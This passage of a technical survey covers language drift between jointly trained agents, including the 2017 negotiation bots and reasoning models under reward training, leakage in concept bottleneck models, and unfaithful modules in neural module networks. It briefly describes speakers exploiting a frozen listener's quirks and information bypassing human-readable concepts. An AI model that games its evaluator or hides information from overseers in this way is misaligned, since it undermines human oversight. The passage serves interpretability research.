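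The image term can detect a swap because it depends on the input as well as the message. A separately trained model scores how well the message fits the photograph, and "woman" fits a picture of a man badly. On its own, the term barely raised the English score, partly because BLEU scores depend on surface form. Models trained with both the image and fluency terms gave the best results, and the researchers found no cases like "punk" in them. But the method needs a picture for every training sentence, and it can only protect meanings that a picture shows.

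### Seeded iterated learning

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, tried to prevent drift without pictures or a language model. They borrowed an idea from research on how human languages evolve. Each generation learns its language from a limited number of examples, so irregular features that are hard to pick up tend to disappear. In the translation game, their method repeats five steps:

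1. Copy the current sender and receiver, called the students, to create two teachers.
2. Train the teachers jointly on the German result for 4,000 steps. They improve at the task and begin to drift.
3. Let the teacher sender translate French captions into English, choosing its most probable word each time.
4. Train the student sender to imitate those translations, for only 200 steps.
5. Freeze the student sender and train the student receiver on its messages for 300 steps.

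Copies of the updated students then become the next teachers. Lu and colleagues keep imitation short so that the student picks up the teacher's regular habits but misses most of its oddities. They checked this with a language model, which in most rounds assigned a higher probability to the student's English than to the teacher's.

They also used a different training signal from Lee and colleagues, a straight-through gradient. The sender passes one sampled word to the receiver, but training computes the correction as if the sender had passed a blend of all its possible words, weighted by probability. This makes the chain rule usable, but the resulting gradient is approximate. Drift appeared under this method too, so the noisy score-function gradient that Lee and colleagues used cannot be its only cause.

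In the paper's main text, ordinary joint training gained 11.32 BLEU in German and lost 10.2 in English. The appendix, which takes each run at its best German score, shows a larger English loss of 14.9. The table uses the appendix figures. Its last column gives the share of messages from which an image-matching model picked the right photograph out of 20. Supervised self-play, an older remedy, keeps training the sender on human translations during joint training, with a weight α on that extra loss.

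| Training on captions | English BLEU | German BLEU | Right photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.39 | 15.68 | 21.9% |
| Receiver only, sender frozen | 29.39 | 22.02 | 21.9% |
| Joint | 14.5 | 27.11 | 9.7% |
| Joint, with length limit | 23.41 | 26.94 | 18.9% |
| Supervised self-play, α = 0.1 | 19.16 | 27.43 | 13.6% |
| Supervised self-play, α = 1 | 29.73 | 27.35 | 23.7% |
| Supervised self-play, α = 5 | 30.84 | 24.64 | 23.5% |
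| Seeded iterated learning | 29.4 | 28.29 | 21.7% |

Freezing the sender gave 55% of the German gain from joint training here, compared with 74% in the earlier experiment, so how much of the gain is lost by freezing varies between setups. The length limit seems to prevent much of the drift, but a language model assigned the shorter messages almost as low a probability as the unlimited ones. English BLEU alone would have made the limit look more effective than it was.

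Seeded iterated learning had the highest German score and left the English score where it started. It still produced nonsense for rare words, turning a caption about a climber on a rock wall into "a man that the datawall of the datad". In a small test with 22 people, judges preferred its English to that of ordinary joint training in 88% of comparisons when they could also read the French. They did not reliably prefer it to supervised self-play or to the original sender.

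The method restrains drift but does not remove its cause. When Lu and colleagues stopped the cycle after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and switched to ordinary joint training, the English score began to fall sharply each time, while the German score kept rising.

Later that year the same group found a weakness in supervised self-play that a table of best scores would not show. In *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, they trained for longer, and after about 150,000 steps the English suddenly collapsed. A larger α only delayed this and lowered the German score. Around the time of the collapse, the gradients from the German task and the human translations began to point in opposite directions. The researchers suspect that this conflict triggers the collapse but don't claim to know how. One likely source of the conflict is the mismatch between the talks, which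 supply the human translations, and the captions.

Seeded iterated learning did not collapse, but its sender became worse at predicting sentences that people had written, since it never returned to human text. The supervised variant combines the two methods. The teacher trains on

task loss + α · loss on human translations

and the student only imitates the teacher, so the student never has to follow two conflicting gradients. This version avoided the collapse and ended with the highest English score of the methods compared, at a similar German score. It predicted human sentences better than plain seeded iterated learning did, though not as well as supervised self-play.

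### The negotiation bots of 2017

Two years before the translation game, Facebook researchers had seen this kind of drift, and newspapers reported it as runaway AI. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained bots to divide books, hats and balls by exchanging messages. Each bot had its own private values for the items, and both got zero points if they failed to agree. The bots first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. One bot then practised against another, with its points as the reward.

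When the researchers updated both bots during practice, the bots' messages diverged from human language. The researchers therefore froze one bot and updated the other on human dialogues once after every four updates on reward. The paper mentions the drift only briefly, to explain this design, and does not measure it in the runs where both bots changed.

The published bots stayed close to English. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts human messages, rose only from 5.47 to 5.86, and the researchers say a change in bargaining strategy could explain some of the rise. Practice against a frozen model raised the bot's average score against that model from 5.4 to 7.1, but its score against people fell from 4.7 to 4.3, as more people walked away without a deal. Bots trained for reward tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, which worked better on the frozen model than on people.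 *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) notes more generally that a fixed listener largely prevents drift, but that a speaker can still learn to exploit the listener's quirks.

Facebook explained the drift and the remedy in a blog post in June 2017. On 20 June, The Atlantic published a sample of the drifted messages, which Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* reproduces. The alarming headlines came about six weeks later, and The Drum's *BBC debunks spate of runaway AI scare stories in the media* (2017) traces them all to the blog post.

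After the bots' English drifted, the Facebook researchers changed the training setup and carried on. The resulting bots negotiated in English with people, few of whom seemed to realise that they were dealing with a machine. Lewis said the team had stopped the drifted chats because it wanted bots that could talk to people. The Independent's *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down* (2017) reported that Facebook had abandoned the experiment after two bots appeared to talk in a language only they understood. The newspaper later amended the article to stress that fear had played no part. Dhruv Batra, a co-author of the research paper, objected in a post quoted by Business Standard that changing an experiment's parameters is not "shutting down AI".

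Whether the bots understood each other is also uncertain. Some of the strange exchanges did end in a deal. Batra suggested that a bot might repeat a word five times to ask for five items, but only as an illustration, and the paper doesn't test whether the repetitions carried information. In the translation game, the sender kept adding words simply because the reward gave it no reason to end its message.

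### Drift in current language models

Few recent experiments measure changes of meaning between two jointly trained language models as directly as the translation game did. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) still relies on Lee and colleagues when it warns that readable communication is not automatically stable under joint training. Cao and colleagues' question-splitting system tests a related failure, but its sub-questions leaked answers in ordinary English.

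The closest recent measurement comes from single models. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before answering and are rewarded only for correct answers. The same network writes and uses the reasoning, so training changes sender and receiver together. Sullivan and Koller trained three small models on school mathematics problems, once with this reward and once by imitating worked solutions. They then gave other language models part of the reasoning, without the question, and asked them to guess the trained model's answer.

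For Llama and Gemma, the other models guessed less well after reward training than after imitation, even when the researchers matched the two versions for accuracy. Qwen showed almost no difference. It could already solve many of the problems, and about two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after its answer. Sullivan and Koller conclude that models drift as they discover new behaviour, although three models and one dataset are weak evidence for a general rule. They also tested whether copies of the same model, trained with different random seeds, could follow each other's reasoning. Reward-trained copies of Llama and Gemma were worse at this than imitation-trained ones, so each run had drifted differently, and an engineer could not count on swapping a module from one run into another.

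They also prove that any limit on drift limits the highest reward a model can reach. This seems to conflict with the translation game, where limiting drift improved the German, because their definition of drift covers the model's answers as well as its language. They measure drift as the divergence between human and model probabilities for the reasoning and the answer together. Suppose people give a wrong answer with probability 0.1 and the model gives it with probability ε. That answer contributes 0.1 · ln(0.1/ε) to the divergence, which grows without limit as ε approaches zero. A model that becomes perfectly accurate therefore drifts infinitely far by this measure, even if its reasoning stays in plain English.

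Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the answers alone can produce the effect. They reply that if people reason wrongly about a hard problem, a model that writes the same reasoning and then answers correctly must be using the words differently. That would not follow if the model wrote better reasoning in ordinary words. They have not yet tested the theorem experimentally, but they cite DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. Penalizing the mixing made the reasoning more readable but reduced performance somewhat. The theorem concerns the best possible model, whereas the translation experiments compared the models that training actually produced, so a constraint can lower the best possible performance and still lead training to a better model.

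Some current systems avoid updating both sides at once. *Memory Intelligence Agent* (2026) pairs a planner with an executor that carries out its plans. Its developers first train the executor with the planner frozen, then train the planner with the executor frozen, so the two cannot shift to a new code together.

*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes regular checks instead. Agents apply each word to the same set of events, and the protocol certifies the word only if their disagreement stays below a set limit. Later tests detect drift, and the agents can then renegotiate the word's meaning. Restricting agents to certified words cut disagreement by 72–96% in simulations and by 51% with fine-tuned language models. But agreement between agents doesn't guarantee agreement with people. Two modules that both use "punk" for "child" would pass unless the test also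 includes a person or a model that has not drifted with them.

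## Concept bottleneck models and the extra information in their concepts

An English sentence can express almost anything, which left the translation agents plenty of room to drift. A concept bottleneck model has a much narrower interface, a fixed list of concepts that people named in advance. One network takes an input and predicts a value for each concept, and a second, usually much smaller network predicts the final label from those values. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this older design for modern neural networks and tested it on two tasks. In one, the model graded arthritis in knee x-rays on a four-level scale, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. In the other, it identified birds in photographs as one of 200 species, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour.

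Concept bottleneck models are attractive because people can read and correct their concepts. If the model predicts a bone spur and a radiologist recognises it as a flaw in the image, she can change that value and get a new grade. When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections, accuracy improved substantially. They expected corrections to work well when the model's concepts were accurate, and proposed checking this on data the model had not trained on. Later experiments showed that corrections can work poorly even when the concepts are accurate.

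### Three ways to train the two networks

Let f be the concept predictor and g the label predictor. For an input x, let c be the true concepts and y the true label. L_c is the concept loss, L_y is the task loss, and λ is the weight on the concept loss, as in the two-bit example. Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes.

- Independent: f minimises L_c(f(x), c), while g separately minimises L_y(g(c), y), using the true concepts as its input.
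- Sequential: f trains in the same way and is then frozen, and g minimises L_y(g(f(x)), y).
- Joint: f and g together minimise L_y(g(f(x)), y) + λ · L_c(f(x), c).

Under independent training, the label predictor trains only on the true concept values, so it cannot influence the concepts or learn to use any extra information in them. In use, it receives predicted concepts, which contain errors that were absent from its training data. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) notes this mismatch and a tendency towards lower accuracy. Sequential training removes the mismatch by training the label predictor on predicted concepts. The label predictor still cannot change the concepts, but it can learn to use any extra information in the predicted values. Under joint training, the task loss also reaches the concept predictor and can reshape the concepts.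 As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network, and as λ approaches infinity, it approaches the sequential scheme.

| Training | Error in knee grade | Error in knee concepts | Wrong bird species | Wrong bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | – | 17.5% | – |

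The knee figures are root mean square errors. On the knee task, joint training had no advantage over sequential training. On the bird task, it closed most of the gap to an ordinary network, and its concepts were slightly more accurate than those of the other two schemes. These figures give no sign that the concepts had acquired extra content.

### One concept that did the work of ten

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues tested for extra information in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) by giving each knee model only one concept. If the interface carries nothing beyond that concept, the model should grade knees only about as well as a label predictor given the concept's true value.

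When a model used only one concept, the concept's true value gave an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Joint training gave errors between 0.44 and 0.50. For the tenth concept, the error was 0.80 with the true value, 0.79 with independent training, 0.75 with sequential training and 0.44 with joint training. A joint model with all ten concepts had an error of 0.42, so the jointly trained value of that one concept contained nearly all the information the full model used to grade a knee. With all ten concepts, the three training schemes differed by only 0.02, so comparing only complete models would have missed the leak.

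Sequential training gave errors much closer to those from the true values, but it may also have leaked a little information, since its errors were equal to or lower than those from the true values for all ten concepts. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training may be the only scheme that meets all their requirements for concept bottleneck models, including that the label prediction depends only on the concepts.

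Margeloiu and colleagues also traced which pixels affected each concept in the bird models. The "wing pattern" output depended on the whole bird under both independent and joint training. This may be partly because Koh and colleagues had given all birds of a species the same concept labels, so a network that recognises the species can predict the wing pattern without using pixels from the wing. Margeloiu and colleagues caution that existing methods for tracing pixels may not work well on these models.

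### Leakage without joint training

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that a concept predictor can leak information about a task even if it has never trained on that task. The task was to classify images of handwritten digits as odd or even, using only two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". The researchers removed every four and five from the data, so both concepts were false for every image. A label predictor given the true concepts could only guess, with 50% accuracy. The researchers then trained a concept predictor, froze it, and trained a label predictor on its probabilities. This label predictor reached 69% accuracy.

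The probabilities carry extra information because they are graded. A nine looks more like a four than a zero does, so it may get a slightly higher probability of being a four, even though neither is a four. The output depends on how far an image lies from the network's boundary for "four", so it preserves part of the image's position among all the digits. The "four" output had a correlation of −0.72 with the first principal component, the single direction along which the images vary most. That component alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy. No loss rewarded the concept predictor for passing on this information, but the label predictor learned to use it.

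Joint training can add far more extra information to the concepts. In another experiment, each input depended on three independent numbers, and the label was whether at least two were positive. The model had concepts only for the signs of the first two numbers. Those signs determine the label when they agree, but when they disagree, the label depends on the sign of the third number, for which the model has no concept.

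The researchers scored the models by AUC, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. The best possible AUC using only the two true concepts is 1 − ¼ · ½ = 0.875, because a quarter of these positive-negative pairs are ties, in which the two known signs disagree within each example. The jointly trained model reached 0.999. Each of its two concept outputs predicted the sign of the missing number with an AUC of about 0.75, whereas an output that carried only its own concept would have scored 0.5.

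To remedy this, Mahinpei and colleagues added a third, unlabelled output for the missing concept, but it did not consistently pick up that concept and sometimes carried information about the first two. Labelling all three concepts did not fully separate them either, since each output still predicted the other two with an AUC above 0.6.

On a different digit task, the group also tested concept whitening, which forces the concept representations to be uncorrelated. They could still predict each concept from the representations of the others. Uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. For example, a number drawn uniformly from −1 to 1 is uncorrelated with its square, even though it determines the square.

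### Hard concepts, embeddings and side routes

Designers have tried both narrowing and widening the interface. A hard concept model rounds each concept to 0 or 1 before passing it on, which removes the graded values that caused the leak in the digit experiment. Mahinpei and colleagues warned that rounding may not be enough. They defined random yes-or-no concepts, each recording which side of an arbitrary plane an image falls on, and found that even a modest number of them captured a surprising amount of information about the digits. Each answer conveys only what its arbitrary definition specifies, so this is not strictly leakage in the sense of information beyond the concept's meaning. But it shows that a high task score from many hard concepts is weak evidence that those concepts matter for the task.

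Rounding can also greatly reduce accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) deliberately left out factors that the task needed. One task was to name an object's shape in images from the MPI3D dataset. Two methods that predict the label from rounded concepts scored 24.2%, while a standard jointly trained model scored 99.9%.

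Concept embedding models, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced in 2022, widen the interface. For each concept, the network computes two vectors from the input, v⁺ for "present" and v⁻ for "absent", along with a probability p that the concept is present. The label predictor receives

p · v⁺ + (1 − p) · v⁻

A person who intervenes sets p to 1 or 0, which selects one of the vectors. The concept loss applies only to p. Parisini and colleagues point out that the vectors can therefore carry any amount of other information from the image as long as p is correct. Correcting p doesn't remove that information, because the network computed both vectors from the image. On the bird data, these models keep essentially the same accuracy after developers remove up to 90% of the concepts. Raising λ helps in ordinary concept models, but in Parisini and colleagues' experiments with these models,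 it made each vector carry more information about the other concepts.

To make embedding models respond to corrections, developers randomly set p to its true value during training. On two of five datasets, Parisini and colleagues found that this made the vector matching the concept's true value carry more information about the label than the other vector. A correction may then improve accuracy because it selects the more informative vector, not because the label predictor uses the concept as its name suggests. Good performance after corrections is therefore weaker evidence of clean concepts in an embedding model than in an ordinary one.

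Some designers deliberately add a side route around the concepts, usually to make up for missing ones. The label predictor becomes g(f(x), ψ(x)), where ψ(x) is a set of unlabelled numbers that the network computes from the input. Koh and colleagues had avoided this design because nobody can then change one concept in isolation. If a radiologist deletes a bone spur from the list of concepts, evidence of the spur may still reach the label predictor through ψ(x). Parisini and colleagues add that a model that relies too heavily on the side route is equivalent to an ordinary network with a list of concepts attached.

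### Measuring leakage with mutual information

A concept ought to carry some information about the label, since a bone spur really does make severe arthritis more likely. Parisini and colleagues therefore count only the excess over what the true concept carries. They use mutual information, I(a; b), which is the average reduction in uncertainty about b that comes from learning a. The uncertainty itself is the entropy, H(b). Let ĉᵢ be the predicted value of concept i and cᵢ its true value. The concept-task leakage of that concept is

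CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

In the two-bit example the label has an entropy of 2 bits, of which the true concept supplies one and the shaded report both, so the score is 0.5. Inter-concept leakage is the excess information that two predicted concepts carry about each other:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

The second term accounts for concepts that really do occur together, such as black wings and dark colouring. A model's overall scores are averages over its concepts and pairs of concepts.

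Accuracy cannot replace such measures, as one comparison shows. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on computer-generated pictures of simple objects, one with λ = 0.1 and the other with λ = 0.01. Both predicted every concept and label correctly. The researchers then replaced the predicted concepts with their true values. The first model was then as accurate as a new label predictor trained on the true concepts, but the second was 67 points less accurate than that predictor. Since the predicted concepts were already correct, the replacement only turned graded values into exact ones, and the second model's label predictor had depended on the grading.

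The researchers tested the leakage scores against that shortfall, measured relative to a label predictor trained on the true concepts. They calculated how closely each score tracked the shortfall across models with different settings, using six artificial datasets and two real ones.

| Leakage score | Correlation with the shortfall, range over eight datasets | Birds | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
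| Concept-task leakage | 0.49 to 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| Inter-concept leakage | 0.41 to 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Oracle impurity score (older) | −0.06 to 0.82 | 0.44 | −0.06 |

The correlation was statistically significant on all eight datasets for concept-task leakage and on five for inter-concept leakage. The older score comes from training extra networks to predict each true concept from the model's output for another concept. It varied widely from run to run and was substantial even for hard models. The new scores are better but far from exact. A correlation of 0.49 means that leakage accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the shortfall among the skin-lesion models.

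The scores also helped identify causes of leakage. Removing concepts that the task needs increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and using a label predictor that is too simple increased it in 7 of 9. Suppose the label depends on whether exactly one of two concepts is present. A linear label predictor cannot compute this from the two values, so joint training may lead the concept predictor to compute it and encode the result in one of the concepts. Designers often choose a linear label predictor because people can read its weights, but this choice can make the concepts less trustworthy.

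*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* proposes a different quantity, the information about the label in all the predicted concepts beyond what all the true concepts supply:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

The two definitions can give different results. Suppose the "wing colour" output also reveals the shape of the beak, and beak shape is on the list of concepts. Concept-task leakage counts this information if it helps to predict the species, but the conditional measure ignores it because the true beak shape is already in c. The conditional measure is therefore better for checking whether unlisted information gets through, and concept-task leakage for checking whether each output represents only the concept it is named after. To estimate the conditional measure, the researchers train one classifier on the true concepts and another on both the true and predicted concepts, then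 compare their errors. The estimate was sometimes negative, which the true quantity cannot be, and most of the tests used synthetic data.

### A near-zero score from a model that bypassed its concepts

All of these measures examine the concepts, so they cannot detect information that bypasses the concepts. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, found such a case using a benchmark of fictional robots. Each robot is either a "Glorp" or a "Drent", according to a rule about its body parts that the researchers control. The rule depends partly on whether the feet are pointy or flat, and feet come in ten shapes. The researchers trained models on a list of concepts that named only the six foot shapes in the training data, then tested them on all ten. They measured leakage in four architectures, using a single training run of each.

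| Model | Concept-task leakage | Inter-concept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embeddings | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic concepts | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

The energy-based model has by far the best scores, but until someone intervenes, it predicts the label from its encoding of the image, not from its concepts. It can therefore use extra information from the image without leaking it into the concepts. When the researchers retrained the model on four seeds without concept losses, it became about 8 points more accurate, so learning the concepts had made the encoding less useful for predicting the label.

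The same paper includes a test that can detect this kind of bypass. The researchers intervened on a model but supplied the answers it had already given, rounded to "yes" or "no". If the label depended only on those answers, it would not change. On the robots that received this intervention, the energy-based model's accuracy fell by 6.0 points, because the intervention made it switch from using the image to using the concepts. The embedding model's accuracy fell by 18.0 points and the probabilistic model's by 17.7.

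The standard model lost nothing, although its leakage scores were well above those of the energy-based model. Its label predictor had trained on true yes-or-no values, so it probably wasn't using the extra information in the model's probabilities. Leakage scores can therefore miss a bypass, and also flag information that never becomes a hidden channel.

The test also exposed a problem with a popular way to avoid the cost of labelling. A label-free model takes its concept values from CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. A label predictor then trains on those scores, so the two never train jointly. Skirzyński and colleagues used CLIP to score the same list of robot concepts. The model's performance on the affected robots fell by 11.3 points when they gave it its own rounded answers, and by 14.7 points when they gave it the true answers.

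The same weakness appeared on photographs of 25 bird species. Correcting every concept raised the accuracy of a model with human labels from 39.6% to 70.6% but lowered that of a label-free model from 84.8% to 44.5%. Each of these figures comes from one seed. On a set of skin images with concepts labelled by clinicians, the accuracy of the model with human labels rose from 69.0% to 83.8%. The label-free model's accuracy fell from 69.7% to 60.0% after up to two corrections per image, then recovered to 68.8% once every concept was corrected. As in the 2021 digit experiment, training the modules separately did not stop the label predictor from using extra information in the graded concept values.

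### Whether leakage is always harmful

Almudévar and colleagues argue that the word "bottleneck" was misleading from the start. The concept loss requires only that each concept be recoverable from its assigned output. An output that contains the concept and the entire image would also meet this requirement, so accurate concepts don't limit what else the outputs carry.

They withheld some known factors from the list of concepts and measured how much the model's representation reduced uncertainty about them, beyond what the true concepts revealed. For factors that help with the task, the reduction on MPI3D was 28.1% in a standard concept model and 35.0% in an ordinary network. On Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated scenes, it was 18.1% and 45.5%, respectively. On bird photographs, it was 3.8% for both. The standard concept models also reduced uncertainty about factors irrelevant to the label,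 by 7.4% on MPI3D and 20.6% on Shapes3D. The concept loss does not penalize keeping such information, even though it does not help with the task.

Their remedy adds a penalty for everything except the concept. For a yes-or-no concept the extra term amounts to

γ · (fⱼ(x) − m(cⱼ))²

where m is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and γ is a weight. Any difference between two inputs with the same concept value now increases the loss. Training also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each output, so faint differences become hard to use.

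With a large γ, the measured leak fell to zero on both artificial datasets. It fell less on real photographs, from 3.8% to 2.4% for birds and from 18.5% to 17.6% for CIFAR-10, a collection of small everyday images. Concept accuracy on the birds fell only slightly, from 96.3% to 95.8%, but task accuracy fell from 77.6% to 73.5% on the birds and from 99.9% to 24.9% on MPI3D. Almudévar and colleagues consider this loss appropriate because the earlier accuracy had depended on information that none of the concepts covered.

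One result suggests that the measurement is incomplete. With a small γ on Shapes3D, the model retained only 2.5% of the information about the withheld factors, yet it named every shape correctly, compared with about 30% for models confined to the listed concepts. The measure covers only the withheld factors, not the label, so the concept predictor may have passed on the shape directly.

Espinosa Zarlenga, who defends some leakage because lists of concepts are usually incomplete, tested this view on birds with only 22 concepts. An independently trained model, which barely leaks, identified 47.6% of the species correctly. A model with the same 22 concepts and a side route of 500 unlabelled numbers reached 73.3%. Such models often ignore corrections, so its training included an extra term, the task loss after someone sets every concept to its true value:

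L_int = L_y(g(f(x) with all concepts set to c), y)

To lower this term, the label predictor has to work well when the named positions contain the true concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesizes that the simplest solution is then to take the concepts from those positions and use the side route only for what they leave out, rather than learn a second copy of each concept elsewhere. Independent training is the extreme case, in which the label predictor trains only on true concepts.

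The results support this. The leaky model's accuracy rose as the researcher corrected more concepts, and after several corrections it exceeded the independent model's accuracy with all 22 corrected. Its concepts were almost as accurate as the independent model's, with an AUC of 93.7% against 93.9%. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights in the two models' label predictors. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same, close to the 4.45 for two independent models trained from different seeds. When the leaky model was trained without the extra term, the overlap was only 2.01. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that several leaky designs become almost completely unresponsive to corrections if their set of concepts is incomplete and their training lacks such a term.

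The two papers are largely about different guarantees. Almudévar and colleagues want predictions to depend only on the listed concepts, so that a person who reads the concepts sees everything behind the prediction. The model with 500 unlabelled numbers does not offer this, and most of its 26-point advantage presumably comes through numbers that nobody can interpret. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model, leaky or not, can fully explain its predictions from an incomplete list. That seems too strong, because a model without leakage makes more mistakes but its concepts still account for every label it gives.

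Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments test the guarantee of fixed meaning, in particular whether a correction has the right effect, and show that leakage need not harm it. But these experiments set concepts to their true values. A radiologist who asks what the grade would be without the bone spur is setting a concept to a false value, and the side route would still carry any evidence of the spur. Good results with corrections therefore don't establish that the model would answer the radiologist's question properly.

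It is also uncertain how well leaked information makes up for missing concepts on unfamiliar data. In the robot benchmark, 40% of the test robots had foot shapes that were absent from training. An ordinary network classified 88% of all test robots correctly, and with the incomplete list of concepts no architecture significantly beat it, even after perfect corrections. The embedding model had encoded whether the unfamiliar feet were pointy, since a simple classifier trained on those robots could recover this with over 99% accuracy. But a classifier trained on the familiar robots scored between 30% and 90% on the unfamiliar ones, depending on the seed, so the label predictor had not learned to use the information in that form. When the researchers instead gave the standard model a single concept for pointy or flat feet, it reached 92.0% after corrections, compared with 85.7% with the incomplete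 list.

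## Question-answering networks built from named modules

Jacob Andreas and colleagues introduced neural module networks in 2016 to answer questions about images. A parser turns each question into a small program, and each step of the program runs a learned module with a name such as find, filter or count. The arrangement of modules changes with the question, and there are more interfaces between them than in a concept bottleneck model, which always sends the same list of concepts to the same label predictor.

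### From a sentence to a program

Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, give the example "All the dogs are black", which the network has to judge true or false. The program is

equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))

An object detector first proposes boxes around things in the picture. Suppose it proposes three, containing a black dog, a brown dog and a cat. The program should then run like this:

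1. find[dogs] gives each box a probability of containing a dog: 1, 1, 0.
2. count turns these into the number 2.
3. filter[black] takes the output of find and keeps only the black dogs: 1, 0, 0.
4. count turns these into the number 1.
5. equal compares 2 with 1, and the answer is "False".

The find module passes its list of probabilities to the later modules, and anyone can check that list against the picture. The program looks like an explanation because it names every step and shows what each one produced. If the answer is wrong, an engineer can look for the first step with a wrong output. But developers typically train the modules together on the final answer alone, which doesn't require find to locate dogs. In an example from the paper, a network correctly answered "False" to this sentence even though find had missed one of the dogs.

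The first module networks had a different weakness. According to Berlot-Attwell (2021), in *Neuro-Symbolic VQA*, they combined the program's answer with that of a second network that received only the question, so information from the question could affect the answer without passing through any module. They also used separate parameters for each word, so learning to find dogs didn't help with finding wolves. A 2017 successor removed the second network and used a single find module, with a vector computed from the question's words to specify what to look for. That vector could also leak other information from the question into the module.

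### Scoring each module against human annotation

Subramanian and colleagues call a network module-wise faithful if each module has learned its intended operation, which they judge by whether its outputs are correct. They tested for faithfulness on images and text.

The image version used NLVR2, a dataset of sentences about pairs of photographs. Its modules worked on top of LXMERT, a pretrained network that encodes words and image boxes together. The researchers supplied the correct program for every sentence, so parsing errors could not cause failures. For 536 examples, experts drew the boxes that each of four modules should select: find, filter, relocate (which moves from one object to a related one, such as a dog's tongue) and with-relation (which keeps objects that stand in a given relation to others).

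A module selected a box if it gave the box a probability above 0.5. The selection was correct if the area the box shared with one the experts had drawn was more than half of the total area the two covered. The researchers calculated precision, recall and F1 for each example and averaged them. The detector did not propose a suitable box for every object, so the highest possible F1 was 0.89.

The text version answered questions from DROP, a dataset of passages that require operations such as counting, sorting and subtraction. Here find spreads its probability over the words of the passage. The researchers marked the correct stretches of text, or spans, for 215 questions and scored each module by

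I = −Σᵢ log(probability the module gives to span i)

Lower scores are better. With natural logarithms, a module that gives half its probability to the only correct span scores 0.69. If there are two correct spans, even a perfect module must split its probability between them, so it scores 1.39. The scores are therefore useful mainly for comparing networks on the same questions.

When trained only on final answers and given the most flexible count module, the image network was 71.2% accurate, nearly matching the 71.7% of LXMERT used without modules. Its faithfulness score was 0.11 out of a possible 0.89. Pooled over all examples, about 7% of the boxes its modules selected were correct. In one case, the find module gave meaningless probabilities to most boxes, but the count module still returned the right number, three.

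### How one module does another's work

The flexible count module received the find module's probabilities and the visual features of each box. It summed the features, weighted by the probabilities, and passed the result through a small neural network. It could therefore learn to recognise the objects itself, which left the find module with little useful feedback.

The simplest alternative is to add up the boxes' probabilities. If the total is too low, training pushes the probabilities up directly, because the count module has no parameters that could compensate. But the sum counts a dog twice if two boxes cover it, and it counts twenty boxes with a probability of 5% each as one object. It also constrains only the total, so finding three cats would give the same answer as finding three dogs. There are formal results on such cases, in which wrong concepts give a right answer. A compromise,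 graph-count, learns to merge overlapping boxes and ignore unlikely ones. It has fewer than 300 parameters and no access to the visual features.

The word vectors were another cause. For "red car", find[car] should select every car and filter[red] should then keep the red ones. The find module receives only the vector for "car", but LXMERT computes that vector from the whole sentence, so it may already contain information about "red". The module can then learn to select only red cars, leaving filter with nothing to do. For a sentence about llamas eating, find[llamas] selected none of the llamas in the picture. Subramanian and colleagues think this was because the module selected only llamas that were eating, and none were. When they computed each module's word vector without the words that the module was not supposed to use, find selected the llamas correctly.

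This leak originates in the pretrained language encoder, which mixes information between words even without joint training. But training on final answers does not penalize the modules for using the extra information.

The text version had a bypass module called extract-answer, which predicted the answer directly from the encoded passage. The researchers included it for questions that the other modules could not express. Whenever the parser chose it, the other modules received no training on that question, and the shared encoder learned to do the reasoning itself.

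A missing module can also distort what neighbouring modules do. To find the longest touchdown in a report of an American football game, find[touchdown] should select all touchdowns and a sorting module should pick the longest. Without the sorting module, find has to do both.

### What the remedies did to faithfulness and accuracy

To supervise find and filter directly in the image version, the researchers first trained them on GQA, another set of questions about images, with an extra loss for selecting the wrong boxes. They used no labelled boxes from NLVR2. The last three columns of the table are F1 scores.

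| Image network | Accuracy | All modules | find | filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible count | 71.2% | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Plain sum | 68.4% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Graph-count | 69.6% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
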